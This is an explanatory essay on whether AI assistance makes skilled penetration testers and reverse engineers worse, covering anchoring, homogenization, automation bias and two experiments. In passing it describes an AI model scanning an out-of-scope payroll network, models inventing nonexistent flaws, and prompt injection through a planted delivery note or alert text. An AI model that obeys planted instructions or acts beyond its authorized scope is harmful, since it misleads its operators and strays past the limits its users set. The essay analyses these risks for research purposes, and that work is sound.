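# When AI assistance makes skilled human red teamers worse

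## What red teamers do, how AI helps them and what "worse" can mean

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The system may be a computer network or an AI model. The practice has a long history in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack so that the organization under attack can improve its defences.

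Many red teamers now work with large language models, AI systems that write text and code in response to instructions. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of testing networks and found that 159 had used such tools for the work in the previous year, though nearly all the replies came from mainland China. In assisted red teaming, a person uses an AI model for ideas, analysis, code, execution or reporting. The benefit is less obvious for someone already good at the job than for a beginner, because the model partly replaces something that worked well before. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what one counts as output.

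### A penetration test from first scan to report

Suppose a regional freight company hires a tester, Ruth, to spend a week trying to break into its network. Her job is a penetration test, an open-ended, authorized attack on a network that ends in a report of findings. Ruth follows the procedure in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

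During planning, before any testing, Ruth and the company agree on rules of engagement. Under NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* definition, these give testers the authority to carry out defined activities without asking again for permission. The rules name one public internet address as the starting point and allow Ruth to attack the office and warehouse networks behind it. They exclude the payroll network, which an outside contractor runs. The authorized scope is everything the rules permit. The company tells Ruth nothing else about its systems, because the exercise imitates an attack by an outsider.

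In the discovery phase, or reconnaissance, Ruth scans the address to see which services respond. She finds a mail gateway and a web portal where customers book and track shipments. She compares their version numbers with public databases of known vulnerabilities and with what she remembers from earlier jobs. An automated scanner does this faster, but Scarfone and colleagues point out that manual work can find new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss. The mail gateway appears to have a published flaw, so she starts there, but she loses most of a day because somebody has already fixed the flaw without changing the displayed version number.

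She turns to the portal. Its tracking-number box passes whatever a customer types straight to the database, so she can enter database commands and the database will run them. She uses this to get a list of staff accounts. One has a weak password, and that account lets her run programs on the web server. From there she can see machines that were not visible from the internet, so she goes back to discovery. Penetration tests loop in this way, with a little access leading to more. By Thursday she controls the warehouse's dispatch database. She also notices a route into the payroll network but leaves it alone.

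Ruth has kept notes all week, and her report lists each vulnerability with the evidence, a risk rating and advice on how to fix it. She marks one item, a password-reset page that looked exploitable, as suspected because she never managed to reset anyone's password.

Much research on hacking skill uses a simpler exercise, the capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which a player proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Yu and colleagues point out that, unlike in open-ended testing, the organizers set the objective and nobody can dispute a success. Ruth had to decide for herself when to give up on the mail gateway, whether her evidence about the password-reset page was good enough and whether she was allowed to follow the payroll route. Dead ends also take up a contestant's time and so affect a contest score, but weak evidence and unauthorized testing hardly affect it.

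### When the target is an AI model

Suppose the freight company's portal gains a chatbot that can rebook shipments. A red teamer can attack it without first gaining a foothold. She can type requests designed to get round its restrictions, or use a prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a delivery note so that the chatbot follows it when it reads the note. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that success in such cases should mean that an attacker with stated capabilities has a feasible way to induce behaviour that defeats the system's purpose. Its example is an assistant that sorts security alerts and downgrades a serious one after reading planted text, without anyone breaking into a server.

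The evidence for a flaw in an AI model also differs from the evidence for an ordinary security flaw. Drawing on experience on Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that an ordinary flaw is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. A tester who has found one prompt that draws a harmful answer from a model doesn't yet know how often it will work, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. AI flaws are also harder to fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary flaw. They advise treating such a weakness as a class of vulnerabilities.

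All this makes successes hard to count. Twenty wordings of one trick could count as twenty successes or as a single weakness. If each wording counts, a red teamer whose AI assistant produces hundreds of them will look very productive.

The two kinds of work overlap. Sinha and colleagues argue that testing AI is a specialized branch of the older practice, since most AI systems wrap a model in many layers of ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video application whose weak point was an outdated media component. In both kinds of work, nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses to be found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. A short list of findings may mean that the system has few weaknesses or that the testers did poor work, so a fair comparison between testers must give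 them all the same target.

### Four ways of handing over the work

Yu and colleagues sort AI help by how much the person hands over. In local assistance, the lowest level, Ruth analyses the target and decides every step, and the model helps with small tasks such as explaining an error message or writing a single command. In subtask delegation, she chooses a larger task, such as writing a script that sorts the scan results, the model completes it, and she decides what to do next. In joint decision making, she and the model discuss the results and revise the plan together, so the idea of starting with the mail gateway might come from the model. In goal-level delegation, she sets the goal, scope and limits, and the model plans and executes many steps in a row while she supervises and steps in when necessary.

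Manual work and judgement pass to the model at different points on this scale. A tester who delegates subtasks may have stopped writing code but still choose every target herself, while another may type every command but follow a route the model proposed. The form of help can also vary within one job. Yu and colleagues split a penetration test into six activities (information gathering, choosing a direction of attack, writing exploits, extending access, verifying results, reporting), and Ruth could do the first five by hand and leave only the report to the model.

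*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers another scale, which adapts the levels of driving automation into six levels for security work, from no tools to full autonomy. It grades the tool, but for harm to a skilled person, grading the division of labour is more useful, because Ruth can use the same program as a reference book in the morning and have it run the attack in the afternoon.

### Three conditions and two subtractions

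A full test of AI help compares three conditions: the person alone (human-only), the AI alone (model-only) and the two together (human-plus-model). Two differences matter, both defined in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Augmentation is human-plus-model performance minus human-only performance. Synergy is human-plus-model performance minus human-only or model-only performance, whichever is better.

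If the person alone scores 30, the model alone 60 and the two together 40, augmentation is 40 − 30 = +10 and synergy is 40 − 60 = −20.

The person did better with help, but the client would have got more from the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three authors, observes that most people who discuss human-AI teams tacitly expect synergy, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two works better alone.

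In the strict sense, assistance makes a red teamer worse only when augmentation is negative. If the person scores 60 alone, the model scores 30 alone and the two score 50 together, augmentation and synergy are both −10. The two measures are equal whenever the person is at least as good as the model. When the model is better, synergy is lower than augmentation by the difference between the model's solo score and the person's. Negative augmentation therefore implies negative synergy, but synergy can be negative when augmentation is not.

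An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model raises people's performance on a task. Researchers can run one without testing the model alone, but then they can't measure synergy. An average can also hide people who do worse with help. If a beginner's score rises from 10 to 60 with help and an expert's falls from 70 to 60, average augmentation is +20.

### The outputs that can get worse

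"Performance" itself covers several things, and help may raise some of them while lowering others.

| Output | Meaning in a penetration test | How help might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Points for findings, averaged over testers | Testers pursue a model's weak lead for too long |
| Best single result | The strongest performance by anyone in the group | The best tester drops an unusual method for the model's usual one |
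| Team coverage | Share of the system's weaknesses that at least one tester finds | Everyone finds the same ones |
| Truth of the report | Whether each finding is real, demonstrated and attached to the right machine | The model writes up a suspicion as a break-in |
| Time | Hours to reach a given result | Checking the model's work takes longer than doing it |
| Respect for the authorized scope | Whether the testing stays off excluded systems | The model scans the payroll network while the tester is looking elsewhere |
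| Later unaided skill | What a tester can do alone after a period of working with AI | Lack of practice |

The last of these losses has a name of its own, deskilling, and an experiment that lasts a day cannot detect it.

A single score can mislead even when no AI is involved. Yu and colleagues give eight points for completely compromising a machine and one for finding a piece of security information with no demonstrated impact. They add up the points, so eight of these minor findings score the same as one complete compromise. They therefore also count each tester's findings, the machines on which the tester found something, and the tester's actions outside the scope.

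A team can find fewer weaknesses in total even when each tester finds more. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses and two unaided testers find 10 each, with 4 in common. Together they find 16. When both use the same AI model, each finds 12, but 11 are in common, so together they find only 13. This kind of loss cannot occur when a client hires only one tester.

### Anchoring, homogenization and diluted craft

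Three mechanisms could produce these losses, and each can take the form of a simple model.

Anchoring means sticking to an early suggestion and adjusting too little to later evidence. If a model had told Ruth on Monday that the mail gateway was the way in, she might still have been attacking it on Wednesday.

Homogenization means that different people's work becomes more alike because they use the same or similar models. For example, five testers who ask the same model where to begin may all begin at the booking portal.

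Diluted craft is a loss of quality caused by the model doing the hands-on work that helps a skilled person understand the problem. If Ruth types database commands herself, she might notice an odd delay in the replies and realize that a second database sits behind the first. The model's summary of the results would leave out the delay.

Homogenization can happen even when the model's advice is good. If five testers all follow the same good lead, the rest of the network goes unexamined. Diluted craft can likewise occur even when the model completes every subtask correctly. It is a loss of quality in the current work, which distinguishes it from deskilling, a loss in what the person can later do without the model.

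People also misuse advice in ways that fit none of the three. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions people who reject correct recommendations because they don't understand them, and people who grow less watchful after a run of accurate outputs. Accepting a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative is similar to anchoring, but only counts as anchoring if the person then fails to revise the judgement as evidence comes in.

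### Who counts as skilled

Researchers generally identify skilled people by job title, certificates, years of experience or self-assessment. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a penetration tester needs extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and some knowledge of how to evade detection. The usual indicators are meant to stand for this knowledge, but none measures it directly. A senior title may belong to a manager who hasn't tested a system in years, a certificate shows that its holder once passed an exam, ten years of experience can consist of repeating the same work, and people rate themselves against the people they know. Yu and colleagues use résumés and records of past projects to place each participant on one of four levels, from practical project experience to extensive real-world testing.

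When the target is an AI model, it is less clear who counts as skilled. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some stated no requirements for participants, while others called for crowdworkers, licensed professionals or security practitioners. In industry, according to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), policy analysts, domain experts and product managers increasingly do this work alongside AI researchers. A physician may be expert at recognizing dangerous medical advice but a beginner at getting a chatbot to produce it. So it helps to ask whether someone is skilled at attacking, judging the results, or working with an AI assistant.

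The choice of skill indicator can reverse a conclusion. Suppose AI help raises middling testers' scores by 10 points and lowers real experts' scores by 10. If a group of "professionals" is four-fifths middling testers and one-fifth experts, it will show an average gain of 6 points, and a reader will conclude that AI help is good for professionals.

A more direct method is to have everyone attack a comparable target unaided first, and rank them by the result. This takes at least one more session of each expert's time. Some of the top scorers will have been lucky the first time and will score lower on the second target with or without a model. The researchers therefore also need a group that attacks both targets unaided, to see how much of the drop is due to luck.

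## How help can lower a skilled person's output: three simple models

A short calculation can model each of the three mechanisms (anchoring, homogenization and diluted craft). These calculations leave out most of what happens in a real test, but they show roughly how good the help must be to benefit a skilled person.

### Anchoring: when a second opinion helps

Suppose Ruth has a list of 100 suspicious web pages and must decide whether an attacker could exploit each one. Alone, she judges 80 correctly. An AI model judges 70 correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Its advice can change her answer only when they disagree, which happens on 38 pages. The model is right on 14 of those (70% of her 20 mistakes), and Ruth is right on the other 24 (30% of her 80 correct answers).

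If she switches to the model's answer on half of the 14 and a quarter of the 24, she gains 7 correct answers and loses 6. If she switches on half of each, she gains 7, loses 12 and ends up with 75 right instead of 80.

More generally, let *p* be the person's chance of being right alone and *q* the model's. When the two disagree, the person adopts the model's answer with probability *a* if it is right and *b* if it is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the advised person's accuracy as

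*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*qa*

The first term covers cases where both are right. In the second, the person is right, the model is wrong and the person holds firm. In the third, the person is wrong, the model is right and the person switches. Subtracting *p*, the accuracy without help, leaves (1 − *p*)*qa* − *p*(1 − *q*)*b*. Help therefore raises accuracy only if

*a*/*b* > *p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))

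The right-hand side, the threshold for gaining from advice, is the person's odds of being right divided by the model's odds. With a model that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.43 for a novice who is right half the time, 1.71 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 8.1 for an expert who is right 95% of the time. The novice gains even if they are twice as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice, while the expert gains only if they are more than eight times as likely to accept right advice as wrong. So the same tool can help novices and harm experts, even if both respond to its advice in the same way. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad (*a* = *b*) gains only if the model is more accurate than they are.

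The ratio determines whether help is good or bad, but not how large its effect is. An expert who ignores nearly all advice will hardly be affected by it.

To measure *a* and *b*, researchers need to record the person's answer before showing the advice, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People adopted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. The AI was right in 77% of cases. With those figures, the formula predicts that a person who is right about 85% of the time would break even. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, though, even the best third of people did better with advice than without it. The formula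 predicts harm for people who are considerably more accurate than the AI, not for everyone who is good at the task.

Changing the interface may not raise the ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice in 68% of trials with one interface and 77% with another, but they also followed wrong advice more often with the second (65%, up from 56%). These rates aren't *a* and *b*, because they include trials where the person would have agreed anyway, but they suggest that the second interface made people follow advice more often without helping them judge it better. Skill at the task doesn't guarantee a good ratio either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI.

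Radiology provides a real example of one tool helping some people and hindering others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read the same 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original study found no significant average effect. Among the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases, the software raised the share of easier cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six best readers, it lowered the share of harder cancers caught by 14.5 points. Six is a very small group, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger (their 95% interval runs from 3 to 26 points).

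### Why experts follow bad advice

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) is the classic work on anchoring. Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

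An unfinished calculation can act as an anchor too. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order and 512 when they were in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. A model's partial analysis of a network might have a similar effect on a tester, although estimating a number in five seconds is very different from testing for a week. Tversky and Kahneman add that experienced researchers are prone to the same kinds of bias when they think intuitively.

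Research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on automated advice and neglect other evidence, is closer to red teaming. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it.

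Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The aided students responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 versus 83.7. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.2 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate.

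These were students, but a review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Experience can still weaken the bias, as it did among radiologists in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

The break-even formula covers only commission errors. If a model lists five promising machines and Ruth never looks at the sixth, she hasn't switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so *b* doesn't include the loss.

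### Where the advice formula fails

People and models often fail on the same hard cases, but the formula treats their mistakes as unrelated. Suppose Ruth and the model are both right on 63 of the 100 pages, instead of the 56 that independence implies. Then she alone is right on 17 and the model alone on 7, so the threshold rises from 1.71 to 17/7, or about 2.4. The model is as accurate as before, but it is less useful to her because it corrects fewer of her mistakes. For a person who is worse than the model, the same overlap lowers the threshold.

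Berger and colleagues found signs of such overlap. When the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person working without AI also rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. Two AI models can also share a mistake. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Asking a second model to confirm the first may therefore give a tester less protection than it seems to.

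A different problem arises when the model is better than the expert. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The threshold is then 0.16, so almost any use of the advice beats working alone, and augmentation is positive. The larger loss comes from rejecting good advice, so synergy may well be negative.

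The formula also requires the person's answer from before they saw the advice. If Ruth asks a model on Monday morning where to begin, she never forms her own answer. If anchoring then led her to spend two extra days on the mail gateway, researchers could detect it only by comparing her with testers who had no model.

### Homogenization: ten testers on one route

Suppose each of ten testers has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, and they work independently. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the team finds it 89% of the time. For *n* testers who each find the flaw with probability *s*, team coverage is

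1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Now suppose an AI model doubles each tester's chance to 40%. On average, four testers find the flaw instead of two. If they still work independently, the team finds it more than 99% of the time. But if all ten follow the one route the model suggests, they succeed or fail together, and the team finds it only 40% of the time.

Real teams will fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the probability that all ten members share one route, and suppose that otherwise they work independently. Coverage with help is then 0.4*c* + 0.994(1 − *c*), which drops below the unaided 89% when *c* exceeds about 0.17. A team that converges on one route in one case out of five therefore has lower coverage than it had without help, although its members' average score has doubled.

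The loss depends heavily on the size of the team. The table keeps the same individual chances, 20% without help and 40% with it.

| Testers | Coverage without help | With help, separate routes | With help, one route | Value of *c* above which help lowers coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 40% | None |
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 40% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 67% | 92% | 40% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 89% | 99% | 40% | 0.17 |
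| 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 40% | 0.02 |

Two assisted testers can share every idea and still find slightly more than two unaided testers. An unaided team of twenty misses so little that help can add almost nothing, and help can greatly reduce what the team finds if it leads everyone to the same ideas. The same arithmetic applies to a company that invites hundreds of outsiders to look for bugs, if many of them consult the same model. Experiments are needed to measure how often testers converge, though some attack routes did recur among assisted testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

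Tversky and Kahneman's findings suggest why a manager might overlook this kind of loss. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed. They preferred to bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance) rather than on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red (a 52% chance). A manager with the same intuition will undervalue ten mediocre testers who work separately.

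People also feel more confident when their sources agree, even if the sources agree because they overlap. But overlapping sources support less accurate predictions than independent ones of the same quality. Ten reports of the same flaw may look like proof of a thorough search even when all ten began with one suggestion from one model.

The coverage formula assumes that everyone searches the whole system. If ten testers divide the network among themselves, only one of them can find any given flaw. Coverage then equals that tester's chance of finding it, so doubling that chance from 20% to 40% also doubles coverage. (Both figures would be higher in practice, because a tester with a tenth of the network has more time for each machine.) Testers who divide the network can still share blind spots. If the model steers all ten towards weak passwords, the team may miss the same kind of database flaw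 in every part of the network.

Unaided testers aren't fully independent either, because they take the same courses and run the same scanners. If the unaided team already shares one route 10% of the time, its coverage is 82% instead of 89%, and help lowers coverage only once *c* passes 0.29. If a very strong model's single route led to the flaw 95% of the time, ten testers following it would beat ten working independently without help.

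### Diluted craft: the cost of checking and the cost of not looking

A model's lead may point to a flaw that doesn't exist, so a tester has to check it. Suppose she finds 0.3 flaws an hour unaided and needs half an hour to check a lead. She would have found an average of 0.15 flaws in that half-hour on her own, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 15% of the leads are real. In general, the share of real leads must exceed *v* × *t*, where *v* is the number of flaws she finds per hour unaided and *t* is the number of hours a check takes.

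The threshold rises with skill. Checking a list of ten leads, one of which is real, takes five hours and yields one flaw. In that time, a beginner who finds 0.05 flaws an hour would have found 0.25 without the list and so gains from it, while the tester who finds 0.3 an hour would have found 1.5 and loses. Faster checks help both of them. If a check took ten minutes instead of thirty, her threshold would fall from 15% to 5%. But if she would have found half of the real flaws anyway, her threshold with thirty-minute checks could be as high as 30%.

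This loss can occur even when the person distrusts the model. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how it can arise with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Making such software more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. Radiologists want to explain why each mark is there, which takes time and attention, and they may then cut short their own search and miss a cancer.

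The calculation leaves out what the tester learns by working on the target herself. Suppose she could spend Monday, an eight-hour day, either exploring the network by hand or checking 16 leads, a quarter of which are real. She would find 4 flaws by checking the leads and 2.4 by exploring, so the leads are ahead by 1.6 at the end of the day. But suppose exploring would also teach her enough to raise her rate from 0.3 to 0.4 flaws an hour for the remaining 32 hours of the week. She would then find another 3.2 flaws, so checking the leads leaves her 1.6 behind by the end of Friday. Including this learning raises the Monday threshold from 15% to 35%. By Friday afternoon the threshold is close to 15% again, because she has little time left to use what she learns.

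These learning figures are invented. The best-known psychological evidence for such a benefit is the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember material better if they produce it themselves, but it comes from much simpler tasks. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave some students pairs of words to read, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply the second word. In all five experiments, people remembered the words they had produced better than those they had read. A later meta-analysis, *The generation effect* (2007), found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies.

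Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, found a similar effect with longer material. They pooled experiments in which people filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order, and found that this improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations over reading the intact text. Extra time did not explain the benefit, which was greatest when the exercise called for a kind of thinking that the text did not already prompt. If the same holds for red teaming, a tester gains little understanding from typing routine commands and more from working out how two machines are connected.

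There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this research. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, people were better at recognizing the words they had produced but no better at recognizing the cue words beside them. Ruth, who might notice an odd delay while typing database commands, would likewise be learning something she did not produce. The effect also shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when one group reads the words and another produces them. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* suggests that people who do both may give more attention to the items they must produce and less to the ones they only read. Psychologists have not settled the cause, and McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, tested seven theories against the results of 310 experiments.

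The calculation changes again if the model is better than the tester at finding flaws and can demonstrate each one. Checking then takes minutes, most leads are real, and a day of manual exploration may never be worth the time. Help could also improve a tester's understanding by taking over tedious work and leaving more time for the parts of the network that need thought. Skitka looked for this kind of benefit and did not find it. Students with the automated aid did no better at a simultaneous steering task, and they rated the work just as difficult.

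## Experiments with skilled attackers and reverse engineers

Advice from a model that is far below expert level should help beginners more than experts, and it may even make experts perform worse. Two experiments with 2024-generation AI models tested this, one with people attacking computers and one with people figuring out how unfamiliar programs work.

### Meta's experiment with Llama 3 405B

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, a large language model that Meta released in July 2024, made people better at hacking. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each person first spent an hour on a challenge from the hacking simulation service Hack The Box, with search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge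 of similar difficulty, with Llama 3 405B in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges, and timed each phase.

Novices completed 22% more phases in the second hour and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant. No novice finished every phase of either challenge.

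The 6% drop cannot be attributed to the model, because everyone worked without the model first and with it second. Practice, tiredness and any difference between the challenges could also have changed the results. Suppose the experts completed 100 phases in the first hour and 94 in the second. If practice alone would have raised their second-hour total to 110, the model reduced it by 16. If the second challenge was harder and they would have completed only 85 phases without help, the model increased the total by 9. The study had no group that attempted both challenges without a model, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

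Wan and colleagues mention practice as a possible confounder. They also mention two influences that would have worked against the model. Some second sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. In one exchange they reproduce, Llama took 37 seconds to answer a question about a printer.

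The contrast between novices and experts is a little more reliable, because both groups worked without the model first. But novices probably learn more than experts from a first hour of hacking, so part of the gap might have appeared without any model.

The model was also weak. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 attack a Windows server by itself in 85 test runs, it found open services efficiently but failed at every exploit it tried. One expert in the human study similarly reported that the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at naming specific exploits. Another complained that it wasted time by "trying to be more helpful than it needed to be". The human study is reasonable evidence that a chatbot from mid-2024 gave experts no large advantage in an hour of hacking, but not that it made them worse.

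### Two programs, one with a model and one without

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) used a design that avoids most of these problems. They studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Analysts do this to understand malware, and attackers do it to find flaws in software whose source code is secret. Ruth might have to do it to find a way in if the freight company's dispatch software came from an outside supplier.

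The 48 participants were 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years' experience, and 24 novices, with an average of two. Each analysed two programs of about 450 lines. The researchers randomized the order and which program each participant analysed with a model's help, so practice and differences in difficulty should affect assisted and unassisted work about equally.

One program, called RPC, is a server that lets only its administrator load a secret file. To load it, a participant has to find the administrator's name in the code and notice that the key protecting the password is easy to guess because it depends on the clock. The other program, called Secrets, stores encrypted files. Its command for displaying a file also opens files in other users' folders, including one that holds a fingerprint of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can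 try every possible key until one matches the fingerprint.

Participants worked in IDA Pro, whose decompiler turns compiled code into something closer to readable source code. They could not run the programs. For the assisted program, they could right-click on a function (a named block of code that does one job) and have a model summarize it, match it to a known algorithm, suggest names, explain library calls or look for vulnerabilities. They could also chat freely with the model. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

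After each program, participants explained in writing how to obtain the secret. Two researchers independently scored each write-up from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven specific facts and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the individual points.

The scoring may have favoured assisted work, because someone who copied the model's label for an algorithm could earn a point without understanding the code. Three of the seven facts about RPC, and two of the seven about Secrets, were the names of well-known algorithms. The models were best at recognizing such algorithms. They accurately named 85% of the functions that contained standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people. (The researchers call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, presumably a misprint.) On the remaining functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a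 difference that could be due to chance.

### Faster novices, unchanged experts

The main measure was the *understanding rate*, a participant's score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts' rates did not change significantly, although their average was slightly higher with a model. Assisted novices were no longer measurably slower than experts.

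The doubled rate could reflect faster work rather than better understanding. Someone who earns 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04 points per minute, and someone who earns the same 3 points in 43 minutes has a rate of 0.07. The published averages don't show how much of the novices' gain came from speed. Basque and colleagues give unassisted scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, but these match the averages for all write-ups, both assisted and unassisted. If both descriptions were correct, assistance would have left the average scores of both groups unchanged, and the novices would have gained only speed. The figures probably cover all the write-ups, because the same passage gives novices an unassisted rate of 0.06 instead of 0.04.

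Experts performed about the same with AI assistance as without it. However, the study included only 24 experts, so it could have missed a modest loss as easily as a modest gain.

Assisted and unassisted experts spent significantly different amounts of time on six functions. Four of these contained standard algorithms for encryption, sorting, decoding and compression, and the assisted experts were much faster on them. The exact speed-up is unclear, since it appears as "at least 248%" in the results, 238% in the introduction and "up to 2.4×" in the abstract. The other two functions contained code written specially for the program. The assisted experts were at least 314% slower on these, and they returned to one of them, which handled users' requests, up to 14 times more often.

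Basque and colleagues think the experts used the time they saved on routine code to study the unusual code. That could be sensible, because the request handler is a natural place to look for flaws, but the extra time did not raise their understanding rate. Perhaps the model's descriptions of the custom code were vague or wrong, and the experts had to keep rereading it. Or perhaps they had skimmed the routine functions and so understood less about what fed into the request handler, which would be a case of diluted craft. We cannot tell which from viewing times alone.

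Apvrille and Nakov (2025) were more enthusiastic about models of the same generation. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, they used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to analyse recent malware for Linux and internet-connected devices. They judged the quality to be equal to or better than that of unassisted analysis, and the work was faster even after they counted the time spent on the model's mistakes. Their case study had no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit. They also stress that an experienced analyst had to guide the model constantly. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, most requests went through menu items with prewritten prompts, which left experts less room to steer. Basque and colleagues suspect that this suited novices better than experts.

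### What went with better and worse understanding

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without a model, but those who had one chose how to use it. The findings about particular ways of using the model are therefore correlations, and most have more than one plausible explanation.

Compilation usually strips out the names programmers gave to functions and variables, so reverse engineers add their own names and comments, or labels, as they work. Experts ended up with an average of 54 labels without a model and 84 with one, while novices ended up with 41 and 67. People who made more labels by hand tended to have higher understanding scores, but the number of labels the model made was not related to their scores.

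Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what it does, and that people skip this step when the model supplies the name. This is the diluted-craft explanation, and it fits the generation effect. But the causation could run the other way, since a person who already understands a function can easily name it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to write every name themselves and others to accept the model's.

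The labelling data also contain a hint that the model's help and manual work can be combined. Only three sequences involving the model were associated with a higher understanding rate, and in each, a manual change followed the model's output. The most common, which occurred 154 times, was reading the model's summary of a function and then renaming the function by hand.

By contrast, people who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to have lower understanding scores, with a correlation of −0.35. The feature may have misled them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it as a last resort.

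More direct evidence of harm comes from three participants who asked a model to look for vulnerabilities in RPC and then reported a buffer overflow (input spilling past the memory set aside for it) that did not exist. The model had suggested the flaw to each of them in a different function, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. Basque and colleagues add in the study's conference slides that all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

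This looks like anchoring, because a long examination of the code did not undo the suggestion's effect. However, the experiment made such mistakes harder to correct, because participants were not allowed to run the program and try to trigger the overflow, as a tester normally would.

The slides put these errors at three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That figure understates how often the model invented flaws, because it includes only those that someone believed and wrote down. One expert, for example, mentioned another false alarm that they had recognized as false. Participants also used the vulnerability-finding feature only 34 times, so if all three hallucinations came from that feature, about one request in eleven led someone to report a flaw that wasn't there.

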